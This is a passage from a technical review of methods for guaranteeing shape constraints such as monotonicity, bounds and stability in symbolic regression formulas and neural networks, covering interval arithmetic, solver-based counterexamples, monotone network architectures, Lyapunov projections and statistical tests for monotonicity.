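For the binding curve x/(1 + x) with x from 0 to 4, the numerator has the range [0, 4] and the denominator [1, 5]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for the quotient, so it fails to prove that the curve stays below 1, although the true range is [0, 0.8]. This overestimate, known as the dependency problem, occurs because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as separate quantities and so includes the impossible case in which x is 4 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator. Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, illustrate the problem with X − X, which should be zero but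 comes out as [a − b, b − a] for X = [a, b].

The same problem affects the test for monotonicity. The quotient rule gives the slope of x/(1 + x) as

((1 + x) − x)/(1 + x)²

The numerator is [1, 5] − [0, 4] = [−3, 5]. The denominator has the range [1, 25], so the computed range of the slope is [−3, 5]. Because the lower bound is negative, a program that requires proof will reject the formula, even though the formula never falls and is the true law.

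The calculation is easy to repair, either by simplifying the numerator to 1, which leaves x in only one place, or by cutting the input range into pieces. On a piece of width w, the numerator is at least 1 − w, so five pieces of width 0.8 are enough.

| Form of the slope | Input range | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((1 + x) − x)/(1 + x)² | 0 to 4 at once | −3 | rejected |
| ((1 + x) − x)/(1 + x)² | five pieces of width 0.8 | 0.008 | certified |
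| 1/(1 + x)² | 0 to 4 at once | 0.04 | certified |

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into five pieces makes 25 boxes for two inputs and nearly 10 million for ten. Programs can save work by cutting only the boxes that remain undecided, a method called branch and bound. Affine arithmetic, an extension of interval arithmetic that Pennachin and colleagues used for symbolic regression in 2010, tracks how quantities depend on each other and would reduce the numerator (1 + x) − x to exactly 1.

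Rewriting a formula can also turn a sampled test into a proof. The stability test for the reaction-rate law checks the sign of A²h(A), with h(A) = −0.1899 + 0.4598/(0.7498A⁴ + 1). Because A appears only once in h, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of h. For A from 0 to 1.168, h is at least 0.002, and for A from 1.178 to 3, it is at most −0.0017. This proves that the sign is correct at every positive concentration up to 3, except in a narrow gap around the equilibrium. With the law's original form, the proof fails unless the range is split, because the lower bound for A from 0.01 to 1.168 is about −0.26.

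Kronberger and colleagues apply interval arithmetic to each candidate formula and its derivatives during the search. Their program gives the worst possible score to any formula whose bounds break a constraint, and calculates the error on the data only for the rest. Haider and colleagues use the bounds in a soft constraint, where the penalty is how far the calculated range extends beyond the permitted one. The unsimplified slope would get a penalty of 3, although its true violation is zero, so the score depends on how the program writes a formula as well as on the values the formula gives.

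Calculating the bounds once takes less computation than evaluating a formula on a whole dataset. The bounds are also useful for finding poles. In the formula with the hidden division by zero, x − 2.005 has the range [−2.005, 1.995], which contains zero, so the program can reject the formula immediately. Maarten Keijzer used interval arithmetic in symbolic regression for this purpose in 2003.

A violation at a single sample point is enough to reject a formula, but sampling can miss violations elsewhere in the range. Passing an interval check proves that a formula meets the constraint over the whole range, although some valid formulas can fail the check. A good program therefore rejects formulas that fail at a sample point, accepts those that pass the interval check, and subdivides the range further or uses algebra to try to settle the rest.

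### Searching for a counterexample

Another approach is to use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, to check whether any input breaks the constraint. To test monotonicity, the solver searches for two inputs a < b in the permitted range with f(a) > f(b). If it proves that no such pair exists, the formula is certified. Otherwise, it returns such a pair.

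A counterexample can also guide the search towards better formulas. The quartic from the binding example falls from about 0.83 at x = 3.6 to 0.77 at x = 4. The program can add this pair of points to its tests, so that later candidates score better if they do not fall between 3.6 and 4. The search then proposes new formulas, and the solver looks for new violations to add to the tests. This gives more guidance than a plain rejection, which does not show where the formula went wrong.

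Krawiec et al. (2018) developed this loop in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* to evolve computer programs that provably meet a specification. It typically found correct programs faster and with fewer tests than the alternatives they tried. Błądek and Krawiec (2019) adapted it to symbolic regression. *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints* (Błądek and Krawiec, 2023) describes a later version that also guarantees that the final formula meets the constraints if the search ends successfully.

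Kubalík and colleagues prefer samples because solver queries are slow and many solvers handle only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Some solvers also accept sines and logarithms but become very slow on large formulas. No general method always gives an exact answer for these functions, so the solver works with a small margin called delta.

Under the usual definition, a "no counterexample" answer from such a solver is a proof, although Kubalík and colleagues conclude that the solver can err in both directions. A reported counterexample is doubtful if it breaks the rule by less than delta, and a program can often settle the doubt by evaluating the formula at the reported input.

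A search for counterexamples also works without a solver, although it then gives no proof. Alif and Afrin drew 20,000 random points, kept those with the worst slopes and moved them to make the slopes worse. They added the confirmed violations to the points at which the network received a penalty. With the added points, violations fell to low levels at a penalty weight 10 to 100 times smaller than random points alone required. On two of the six datasets, random points alone did not reach those levels at any weight tested.

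### Sums of squares

For polynomials, there is an elegant way to prove that a value is never negative: write it as a sum of squares. Take the cubic x³/3 − x² + 2x, whose slope is x² − 2x + 2. For x from 0 to 4, interval arithmetic bounds the slope by −6 and 18, so it cannot show that the cubic rises. But the slope is also

x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1²

A square is never negative, so the slope is at least 1 for every x, inside the range and outside it.

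A program can look for such squares automatically. It writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of powers of x and Q is a symmetric matrix. In the example, z = (1, x) and

Q = [ 2 −1 ; −1 1 ]

If Q has no negative eigenvalue, the polynomial is a sum of squares. Here the determinant is 1 and the trace is 3, so both eigenvalues are positive. Larger polynomials allow many choices of Q, and semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, searches among them. If the constraint applies only from 0 to 4, the same method can search for a way to write the polynomial as s₀(x) + s₁(x)·x(4 − x), where s₀ and s₁ are sums of squares. This expression is non-negative in that range because x(4 − x) is.

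The main limitation, as Haider and colleagues note, is that the problem grows quickly with the number of inputs and the degree of the polynomial. At degree 4, the matrix has 6 rows with two inputs and 66 with ten. At degree 10, it has 3,003 rows with ten inputs. With more than one input, some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so failing to find a sum of squares does not prove that the constraint is violated. The method also does not apply directly to formulas with exponentials or sines.

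### Certifying that a neural network is monotonic

Many neural networks consist of ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, whose slope changes only where a unit switches on or off. Liu and colleagues used this property to test monotonicity exactly.

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The slope with respect to input ℓ is then

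∂f/∂xℓ = Σ aᵢ wᵢℓ zᵢ

The program looks for the smallest value that this sum can take. It cannot choose the zᵢ freely, because each must agree with the same input x. Two conditions ensure this, where uᵢ and lᵢ are the largest and smallest values of wᵢ·x + bᵢ in the permitted range:

wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ)

The first condition forces zᵢ to be 1 when wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive, and the second forces it to be 0 when that sum is negative. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the smallest slope is at least zero, the network's output never decreases.

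A small example is f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x from −1 to 3. The slope is 0 when both units are off, 2 when only the first is on and 1 when both are on. If only the second were on, the slope would be −1, but no x is both below 0 and above 1. Interval arithmetic would include this impossible case and so reject the network. The mixed-integer test excludes the case and certifies that the network's output never falls as x increases.

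In the worst case, the solver has to consider a huge number of on-off patterns. But it can often stop early, because a lower bound of zero on the slope is enough for a proof. Liu and colleagues certified networks with 100 hidden units in less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer, but they call exact solutions impractical for problems with about 1,000 whole-number variables.

They also use the test to decide when to stop training:

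1. Train the network with a penalty on negative slopes, measured at 1,024 fresh random inputs in each step.
2. Run the mixed-integer test.
3. If the test fails, multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again.

The basic penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so Liu and colleagues added a small safety margin b. Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)², cannot provide this margin because it stops pushing the slope upwards once the slope exceeds −b, which is still negative. A penalty of max(0, b − slope)² would provide it.

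In deeper networks the slope involves products of the zᵢ from different layers, and the number of variables grows. Liu and colleagues therefore divide a deep network into blocks of two layers and require each block to be monotonic. This condition is sufficient for the whole network to be monotonic but not necessary, because two decreasing blocks together produce an increasing function, which the test would reject. Training penalises negative slopes in every block to avoid such rejections.

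### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Probably no method will be fast on every network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that testing a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but a method that could always prove quickly that there are none would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Testing for monotonicity is exactly as hard as checking that a network's outputs stay within given limits, so software that checks such limits can also test monotonicity once a program has translated the question.

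This result concerns the hardest cases, and the practical tools have improved considerably. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) identifies the state of the art as α,β-CROWN, which calculates provable bounds on the value of each unit in a network. But Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) write in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* that exact methods in the field still scale poorly with the number of units, and that methods that calculate bounds layer by layer accumulate error in deep networks and over wide input ranges.

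Alif and Afrin recently tested both kinds of check on the same networks. Random sampling showed, with 95% confidence, that each network trained with counterexample guidance violated the rules on less than 0.2% of the input box. Yet a targeted search found violations of 63% of the rules it tested on these networks, with slopes between −0.10 and −0.19. Within 30 seconds per rule, branch and bound proved monotonicity on only a quarter of the input box on average. It did not prove any rule over the whole box for networks that relied on penalties.

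The mixed-integer method also performed poorly in preliminary runs, failing to finish within 90 seconds per rule even with 80 on-off variables. Liu and colleagues had needed less than 4 seconds for 100 units, but the two results are hard to compare directly. Liu and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer, using a commercial solver on a powerful computer. Alif and Afrin tested networks with two hidden layers, where the slope contains products, using a free solver on a computer with 8 GB of memory. They note that longer runs, tighter bounds or training aimed at certification might have succeeded.

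Asking a narrower question can make the problem manageable. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes an industrial system that detects wildfires in images. The developers take one background and one fire and vary only the fire's intensity. They add a layer at the front of the network that turns this number into an image, so a standard tool can check the network's response over the whole range of intensities. Each proof applies only to one combination of background and fire.

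Interval arithmetic remains useful for short programs and formulas. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) uses it to check control rules for a process that thins a workpiece. The check calculates the range of every intermediate value without running the rules. If the current thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and the target is between 5 and 15 mm, the remaining reduction is between −10 and 105 mm. The negative values are cases where the workpiece is already thinner than its target. The check treats the two thicknesses as unrelated, so it is stricter than necessary if those cases never occur in practice.

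Formulas from symbolic regression are usually closer in size to these control rules than to a neural network. Wu and colleagues, for example, limit theirs to 18 symbols and operations. When such a formula has few inputs, simplifying it and splitting its input range into smaller pieces is often enough for a proof over the whole range, so there is little reason to test the final candidate only at sample points.

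For networks, it can be easier to choose a structure that simplifies the proof. Fingerhut and colleagues build a network as the difference between two parts whose outputs never decrease as an input increases. The network's output is then at least the first part's value at the bottom of the input range minus the second part's value at the top. Swapping the top and bottom gives the upper bound, so both bounds together require only two evaluations of the network. The method is much faster than α-CROWN, a relative of α,β-CROWN, and its calculated ranges were only 5.1% wider on deep networks.

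The dependency problem remains, however. One of their examples is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. Splitting it into two parts as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2. A better split, min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0), narrows them to −1 and 1. No split gives tighter bounds over the whole range, so the method cannot prove in one step that the function is never negative. Cutting the range at x = 1 gives the exact bounds of 0 and 1.

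In the experiments by Alif and Afrin, the only networks that passed certification were those whose structure made a violation impossible from the start.

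## Models built so that they cannot break the constraint

A model can have a form that meets the constraint for every value of its parameters. For the cup of coffee, one such form is T(t) = 20 + exp(n(t)). An exponential is always positive, so this model stays above the room's 20 °C whatever formula or network is used for n. A program can fit n to the readings in the usual way without testing the constraint.

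### Bounded outputs

A squashing function can keep a model's output between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so l + (u − l)·s(z) always lies between l and u. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (Min, Richards and Azizan, 2023) uses tanh in the same way to keep a controller's commands within a motor's limits. In this case the squashing matches physical behavior, because motors saturate.

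In a scientific model, squashing can hide a bad fit. Suppose a program clips the quartic from the binding example, replacing every output below 0 with 0 and every output above 1 with 1. The clipped curve still passes through all five readings and now obeys the bounds everywhere, but at x = 6 it predicts that no sites are occupied, when the true share is 0.857. The clipped model would pass a bounds test whatever it had learned, whereas the unclipped output of −3.57 is clearly wrong, so it makes sense to run the test before clipping. Clipping also hampers training, because while an output lies beyond the limit, small changes to the parameters don't change the clipped value, and the program can't use it to work out how to adjust them.

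Squashing can conflict with another constraint, too. A logistic output never reaches exactly 0, so it cannot satisfy the condition that y = 0 when x = 0. A better form for the binding curve is

y = 1 − exp(−m(x))

where m is zero at x = 0 and never falls. Then y also starts at zero, never falls and stays below 1. The true law corresponds to m(x) = ln(1 + x), so this form does not exclude it. The remaining task is to build a function m that cannot fall.

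### Networks that can only rise

Each unit in a standard network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through an activation function such as the ReLU. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any unit in the first layer, and therefore cannot lower any unit in later layers or the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof and squares each trainable number to get a weight, so the trainable numbers can take any value. Other networks use the absolute value or the exponential. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces the approach to Archer and Wang in 1993.

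A ReLU bends upwards, and adding or nesting ReLUs with non-negative weights can only produce another curve that bends upwards. The binding curve and ln(1 + x) both bend downwards. The best fit from such a network to the binding curve's true values at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is a straight line, 0.173 + 0.185x. This line has an NMSE of 0.19 and exceeds 1 from about x = 4.5.

The traditional remedy was an activation that levels off on both sides, such as the logistic function. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto point out that this bounds the network's output, so the network cannot follow a trend that keeps rising. They add that training can be very slow if many units start on the flat parts of their activations.

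Min-max networks, which Joseph Sill introduced in 1997, avoid bounded activations. They take the largest of several minima of linear functions whose slopes are all non-negative. A single minimum is enough for the binding curve:

min(0.5x, 0.333 + 0.167x, 0.5 + 0.083x, 0.6 + 0.05x)

This function passes through all five true values up to rounding, and it can never fall. But it rises above 1 beyond x = 8, because guaranteeing monotonicity does not enforce the bounds. With enough linear pieces, min-max networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function. They were hard to train because only one linear piece determines the output at each input, so each reading adjusts only that piece. In 2024, Christian Igel published a smooth version that fixes this.

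Lattice networks store output values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. The function rises if the stored values rise from each corner to the next. The drawback is that a single lattice with d inputs needs at least 2ᵈ corners. A third design, by Antoine Wehenkel and Gilles Louppe in 2019, uses a network to produce a strictly positive slope and integrates that slope.

Sartor and colleagues found a simpler solution. They proved that a network with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function with only four layers if its activations alternate between ReLU, which is flat and then rises, and its mirror image, −ReLU(−z), which rises and then stays flat. Weights that are all zero or negative also work with ordinary ReLUs, as long as the number of layers is even. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) never falls, because its two minus signs cancel, and it bends downwards,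 because it rises until x = 1 and then stays flat.

Their final design lets each weight have either sign and picks the activation to match. For a layer with input x, positive weights W⁺, negative weights W⁻ and activation σ, the output is

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

Both terms rise with x. On five datasets, this network did at least as well as every other monotonic method compared. When predicting the fuel economy of cars, its mean squared error was 7.3, compared with 10.3 for non-negative weights with logistic activations. The differences were tiny on the COMPAS data, where the same two methods had accuracies of 69.5% and 69.3%, and the certified networks of Liu and colleagues had 68.8%.

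More recently, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, built a network in which every connection is a learned curve of one variable that can only rise, so a scientist can plot the curves and read them one at a time. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes "Max-Monotone Networks", which pass maxima of linear functions through small monotonic networks and then take the minimum. The proof that they can approximate any suitably smooth monotonic function sets each small network to the identity, which leaves Sill's construction with the minimum and maximum swapped.

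Sign constraints seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Fingerhut and colleagues compared an ordinary network with their own, which is built as the difference of two monotonic parts. With eight layers, R² fell from 0.9997 to 0.9964 on an artificial function, from 0.9931 to 0.9868 on a pendulum and from 0.9985 to 0.9984 on a system of water tanks.

### A projection that guarantees stability

Stability is harder to build in, because it concerns where a system ends up after a long time. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, solved this by training two networks together. One is an unconstrained network g that proposes a rate of change. The other is a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity that must always fall away from the equilibrium. The model's actual rate of change is

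f = g − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·g + αV)/|∇V|²

The aim is for V to fall at a rate of at least αV, where α is a positive constant. If the model followed g, the rate of change of V would be ∇V·g. There are two cases:

1. If ∇V·g is at most −αV, the ReLU is zero and f equals g.
2. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough of g in the direction of ∇V to bring the rate of change of V down to exactly −αV.

In both cases V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), so the state converges exponentially to the equilibrium. The vector f is a projection of g, meaning the closest vector to g that meets the condition.

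Take g = 0.5x, which runs away from zero, with V = x² and α = 1. Then ∇V = 2x and ∇V·g = x². The ReLU receives x² + x² = 2x², and |∇V|² = 4x², so

f = 0.5x − 2x · 2x²/(4x²) = 0.5x − x = −0.5x

The system now decays instead of growing. The rate of change of V is 2x · (−0.5x) = −x², which is exactly −αV. A proposal of g = −2x would already satisfy the condition, so it would pass through unchanged.

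The formula divides by |∇V|², so V must not have a flat point except at the equilibrium. Manek and Kolter therefore make V convex, using non-negative weights between its hidden layers and smoothed ReLUs. Such networks can only represent convex functions, which is a limitation when fitting monotonic curves but suits a bowl-shaped energy like V. They also shift the network's output so that V is zero at the equilibrium and add a small multiple of |x|². If a convex V is too restrictive, an invertible network can first warp the inputs.

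The theorem applies even to untrained networks with random weights, but it requires g to be zero at the equilibrium. Manek and Kolter did not state this condition, which Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano (2022) point out in *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models*. If g = 1, with the same V and α, the projected rate is 1 when x is just below zero and −0.5x when x is just above it. The rate therefore jumps at the equilibrium, where the formula divides zero by zero.

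Manek and Kolter tested the method on damped pendulums with up to eight links, simulated for about 1,000 time steps. For the eight-link pendulum, the errors of the stable model and an ordinary network both grew at first. The stable model's error shrank towards the end, while the ordinary network's kept rising. The paper reports these errors only in graphs. The late improvement is partly automatic, because any model that comes to rest at the right point ends with a small error, however badly it predicted the earlier motion.

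The second test generated video from a compressed description of each frame, consisting of 320 numbers. An ordinary network quickly diverged and produced a static image, while the stable one kept generating realistic frames for a long time. But exponential stability means the stable network's compressed state must approach a single point, so its video would eventually freeze.

### Extensions to noisy systems and repeating motion

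Many data sets record a system at regular intervals. For these, *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) has a network predict the next state and shrinks the prediction if V would not fall enough. Suppose V = x², V must fall by at least 10% in each step, and the network predicts a move from x = 2 to x = 3. V starts at 4, so it may be at most 3.6 after the step, but the prediction would raise it to 9. The model therefore multiplies the prediction by 3.6/9 = 0.4 and moves to x = 1.2.

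This simple rule shrinks the prediction more than necessary, since moving to 1.90 would meet the limit. Lawrence and colleagues also offer a version that finds the exact factor and works without a convex V, but it must solve an equation numerically whenever a prediction needs correcting. For random systems, they apply the rule to the average prediction and make the spread shrink along with V. The method therefore cannot model systems whose noise persists, such as a particle that water molecules keep jostling around its resting position.

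A beating heart or a flickering flame does not come to rest. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) replaces the stable point with a stable set, such as a closed loop. The modeller chooses a simple shape, such as a circle, and an invertible network learns to bend it into the loop that fits the data. V then measures the distance from the circle.

The researchers tested this on the swirls that form behind a cylinder in a stream. The training data covered only the early phase, before the swirls settled into a regular rhythm. An ordinary network and a model with a single stable point both failed to reproduce the rhythm. The model with a stable loop produced a plausible one, though its timing was slightly off. The researchers had to build in the knowledge that a loop exists, which the other models did not learn from the early data alone.

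Later work has applied the projection to controlled systems. Kashima et al. and Min et al. each train a controller together with a model that the controller is guaranteed to stabilise. Min et al. also drop the requirement that V be convex and set a minimum of 0.001 on the divisor |∇V|². The correction is too weak wherever the true value is smaller, so the guarantee depends on V having no flat regions after training. *PolarNet* (2026) addresses this by using a more flexible network for V that can have only one flat point.

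When engineers already know a machine's equations, they cannot project the machine itself onto stable behaviour. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) therefore trains the controller using a stand-in model projected onto stable behaviour, and verification remains a separate step.

### When the guarantee excludes the truth

A guarantee is useful only if the true law satisfies it. Global exponential stability allows exactly one equilibrium, but the reaction-rate law from PG-SR has two, at A = 1.173 and at A = 0. If a model is globally stable about 1.173, V must also fall at A = 0, which requires the concentration to rise. The model must therefore give a positive rate at A = 0, predicting that the chemical forms from nothing.

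The size of the error depends on V and α. With V = (A − 1.173)² and α = 0.1, the model's rate below the equilibrium must be at least 0.05(1.173 − A). This minimum is 0.059 at A = 0, where the true rate is zero, and 0.049 at A = 0.2, more than four times the true rate. The true law breaks this condition everywhere below A = 0.39, so no amount of data can correct the model there.

A checker might not notice the mistake. The boundary condition that Xiao and colleagues set at A = 0 rules out only negative rates.

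Working with the logarithm of A seems like an easy repair, because it moves A = 0 infinitely far away. The rate at zero is then correct, but exponential stability still demands too much nearby. With the squared distance between the logarithms as V and α = 0.1, the rate at A = 0.01 must be at least 0.0024, about 90 times the true value. A form that does include the true law, at least as a limit, is

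f(A) = A(1.173 − A) · exp(n(A))

For any network n, this rate is zero at both equilibria, positive between them and negative above 1.173. This form guarantees the direction of change but not a minimum speed.

The pendulums in Manek and Kolter's own experiments have the same problem. A globally stable model allows only one equilibrium, but a rigid pendulum with n links has 2ⁿ (256 for eight links), because in theory it can balance with each link pointing either straight up or straight down.

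Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) explain the general difficulty in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*. Many systems return to an equilibrium only from some starting points, called its region of attraction. On the edge of this region the true V hardly changes, but the projection still requires V to fall at a rate of αV. The resulting error can be small only if V is extremely steep there. Their own projection makes V change at a rate of −ω(1 − V²), where ω is positive away from the equilibrium. V therefore falls inside the region, where it is below 1, and stays constant on the edge, where it equals 1. In the reaction example, the edge would be at A = 0, where the rate could be zero.

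Other systems have several stable states. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues, 2026) studies the Duffing oscillator, which can come to rest at position q = 1 or q = −1. The paper starts from an existing network that learns an energy function and in which friction can only reduce that energy. Making the energy convex guarantees stability but allows only one resting position, so the network learned one of the two and missed the other.

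Their remedy is to multiply several convex functions, each of which is zero at one resting place. This fits the Duffing oscillator particularly well, because its true potential energy, ¼(q² − 1)², is ¼(q − 1)²(q + 1)². They trained each network on 50 trajectories and measured the error in the rates of change on test data, averaged over ten runs:

| System | No constraint | One stable state | Several stable states |
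|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 0.0039 | 0.0883 | 0.0009 |
| Asymmetric Duffing oscillator | 0.0065 | 0.0640 | 0.0034 |
| Pendulum over four magnets | 0.0152 | 0.0842 | 0.0248 |

The wrong guarantee made the error 5 to 23 times as large as with no guarantee. The right one helped on two systems and hurt slightly on the third. It also relied on a lot of prior knowledge, since Heilig and colleagues specified the number of stable states and started the search near those states' true positions.

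Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, need less information. They write the rate of change of the state x as f(x)(x − g(x, u)), where f is always negative and u is a control input. The state therefore always moves towards a target g, which can differ between starting points. This form by itself excludes very little, because any rate F can be written this way with f = −1 and g = x + F. Restricting g to a bounded range would at least prevent runaway trajectories.

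### Why formula search mostly relies on checks

Building the constraint into a neural network often saves a great deal of work, because the trained network does not have to be certified. A network with non-negative weights takes little more computation to run than an unconstrained one. The projection takes more, since every prediction requires computing g, V and the gradient of V.

Building the constraint into a formula saves less work than building it into a network, because a short formula is comparatively easy to check. It can also make the formula too complicated to read, which removes its main advantage. Applying the projection to a simple law adds a second function, its gradient and a ReLU. In Manek and Kolter's model of a single pendulum, the unconstrained network alone has more than 10,000 parameters, while the textbook law has one term for gravity and one for friction.

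In formula search, the closest equivalent to building a constraint into the model is a grammar, a set of rules for which expressions the search may generate. *Neural-Guided Symbolic Regression with Asymptotic Constraints* (2019) compares formula search to writing programs in a restricted language. A grammar can easily exclude sines. It can also easily make biomass a factor of every growth law, which guarantees zero growth at zero biomass as long as the other factor stays finite.

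Monotonicity is harder to express this way. The sum of two increasing functions is increasing, but their quotient may not be, so a grammar that allows only operations guaranteed to keep a function increasing would exclude x/(1 + x). It could accept the same law written as 1 − 1/(1 + x) if its rules allowed subtracting a decreasing function. Every new type of constraint would need new rules, and the rules for different constraints might conflict, whereas a checker would need only another test. Accordingly, most of the methods that Kubalík and colleagues describe in their 2023 overview of earlier work test formulas, though one uses expert knowledge to decide which components to permit.

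Another reason is that the search for a good formula may pass through formulas that break the constraint. A formula changes by whole terms, whereas training moves a network's parameters in small steps, and every step leads to another valid model. When Xiao and colleagues made PG-SR discard every violator from the start, instead of tightening the penalty gradually, its extrapolation NMSE on the *E. coli* task rose from 0.0016 to 0.30, while its error under familiar conditions hardly changed.

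## Deriving constraints from noisy measurements

Checkers and built-in guarantees both require a constraint that is already known. For the binding curve, we know from chemistry that adding more of the substance never empties sites. Often, however, theory gives only a vague expectation, and an analyst has to judge from the measurements whether a quantity rises, levels off or returns to an equilibrium.

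### A rule for every reading

A pointwise rule must hold at every reading or input. For example, the rule "each reading exceeds the previous one" fails at the last two binding readings, 0.78 and 0.77.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, which is close to the size of the actual errors. The difference between two readings contains the noise of both, so its standard deviation is 0.03 × √2 = 0.042. The fall of 0.01 is about a quarter of this standard deviation, so it is not evidence of a decline. The true curve rises by 0.05 between these two points, but noise of this size makes the rise look like a fall in about 12% of experiments.

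More readings make the problem worse. If the laboratory took a reading every 0.1 from x = 0 to x = 4, the true rise between the last two would be only 0.004, and noise would put them in the wrong order 46% of the time. A statistical constraint avoids this because it applies to a trend or an average and allows for noise.

### Averages, trends and isotonic regression

The simplest statistical constraint compares averages. The mean of ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.03/√10, or 0.0095. In the experiment with a reading at every 0.1, the true means for x from 2.1 to 3.0 and from 3.1 to 4.0 are 0.716 and 0.779. Their difference is 4.7 times the standard deviation of the measured difference, so the measured means will almost never come out in the wrong order. *Testing convex hypotheses on the mean of a Gaussian vector* develops formal tests from comparisons of neighbouring averages. However,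 averaging can hide a dip much narrower than a bin.

A trend test uses all the readings together. Kendall's tau, for instance, is based on how many pairs of readings rise and how many fall. The five binding readings form ten pairs, nine of which rise. If there were no trend, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely, and only five of them have at most one falling pair, so the chance of such a result would be about 4%. The result is moderate evidence of an upward trend, but it doesn't rule out a dip somewhere in the curve.

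Fitting a simple curve and checking its slope is riskier. Chetverikov (2012) warns in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* that a test based on a straight line can miss real declines, and one based on a parabola can find declines that do not exist. The second problem occurs with the binding curve even without noise, since the parabola that best fits its five true values peaks at x = 3.3 and then falls.

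Isotonic regression assumes only that the values never fall. It finds the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest total squared distance from the readings. Samworth (2025), in *Nonparametric inference under shape constraints*, places such methods between fitting a fixed formula and fitting a flexible curve that needs careful tuning. The standard procedure, the pool adjacent violators algorithm, is short:

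1. Go through the readings in order of x.
2. If a value is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average.
3. If that average is lower than the value before it, include that value in the average too.
4. Continue until no value is lower than the one before it.

Only the last two binding readings need pooling, so the result is 0, 0.53, 0.64, 0.775 and 0.775. The "plateau curve" from the first comparison of candidates passes through exactly these values.

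The size of the adjustment measures how strongly the data contradict monotonicity. Two readings move by 0.005 each, so the total squared adjustment is 0.00005, or 0.06 when divided by the noise variance of 0.0009. If the true function were flat, noise alone would push this figure above 7.7 in 5% of experiments. The figure would have reached 7.7 if the last reading had been about 0.66 instead of 0.77.

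### Tests for larger data sets

With more data, an analyst can look for local declines. The null hypothesis is usually that the function never falls. Most tests base their threshold on the size of the declines that noise would produce if the function were flat, because a flat function gives the most false alarms.

Adrian Bowman, Chris Jones and Irène Gijbels published one such test in 1998. It draws a smooth curve through the data by fitting a straight line in a window around each input, and widens the window until the curve no longer falls anywhere. If this takes an unusually wide window, the test rejects monotonicity. It works badly when part of the true curve is flat, because noise creates small dips there, and removing them also takes a wide window.

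Hall and Heckman (2000) avoid this problem in *Testing for monotonicity of a regression mean by calibrating for linear functions*. They fit a separate straight line to each short run of neighbouring readings and compare the steepest fall with what noise around a flat curve would produce. The R-universe documentation for an R version of the test recommends at least 300 observations.

Ghosal, Sen and van der Vaart (2000), in *Testing Monotonicity of Regression*, use a local version of Kendall's tau. At each input they count rising and falling pairs among nearby readings, and they reject monotonicity if the excess of falling pairs is too large anywhere. They tried the test on simulated data with inputs from 0 to 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which it rejected monotonicity:

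| True curve | 50 readings | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Arch, x(1 − x) | 42.9% | 73.5% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Rising line with a bump at the left | 10.7% | 50.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Narrow dip at x = 0.25 | 2.6% | 8.0% | 75.7% | 100% |

With 100 readings, the test missed the narrow dip 92% of the time. The arch ends as low as it starts, but with 50 readings the test still missed it more than half the time.

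Chetverikov's own test generalises this approach. Its statistic adds up the falls and subtracts the rises over all pairs of readings:

b = Σ (Yᵢ − Yⱼ) · Q(Xᵢ, Xⱼ), summed over pairs with Xᵢ < Xⱼ

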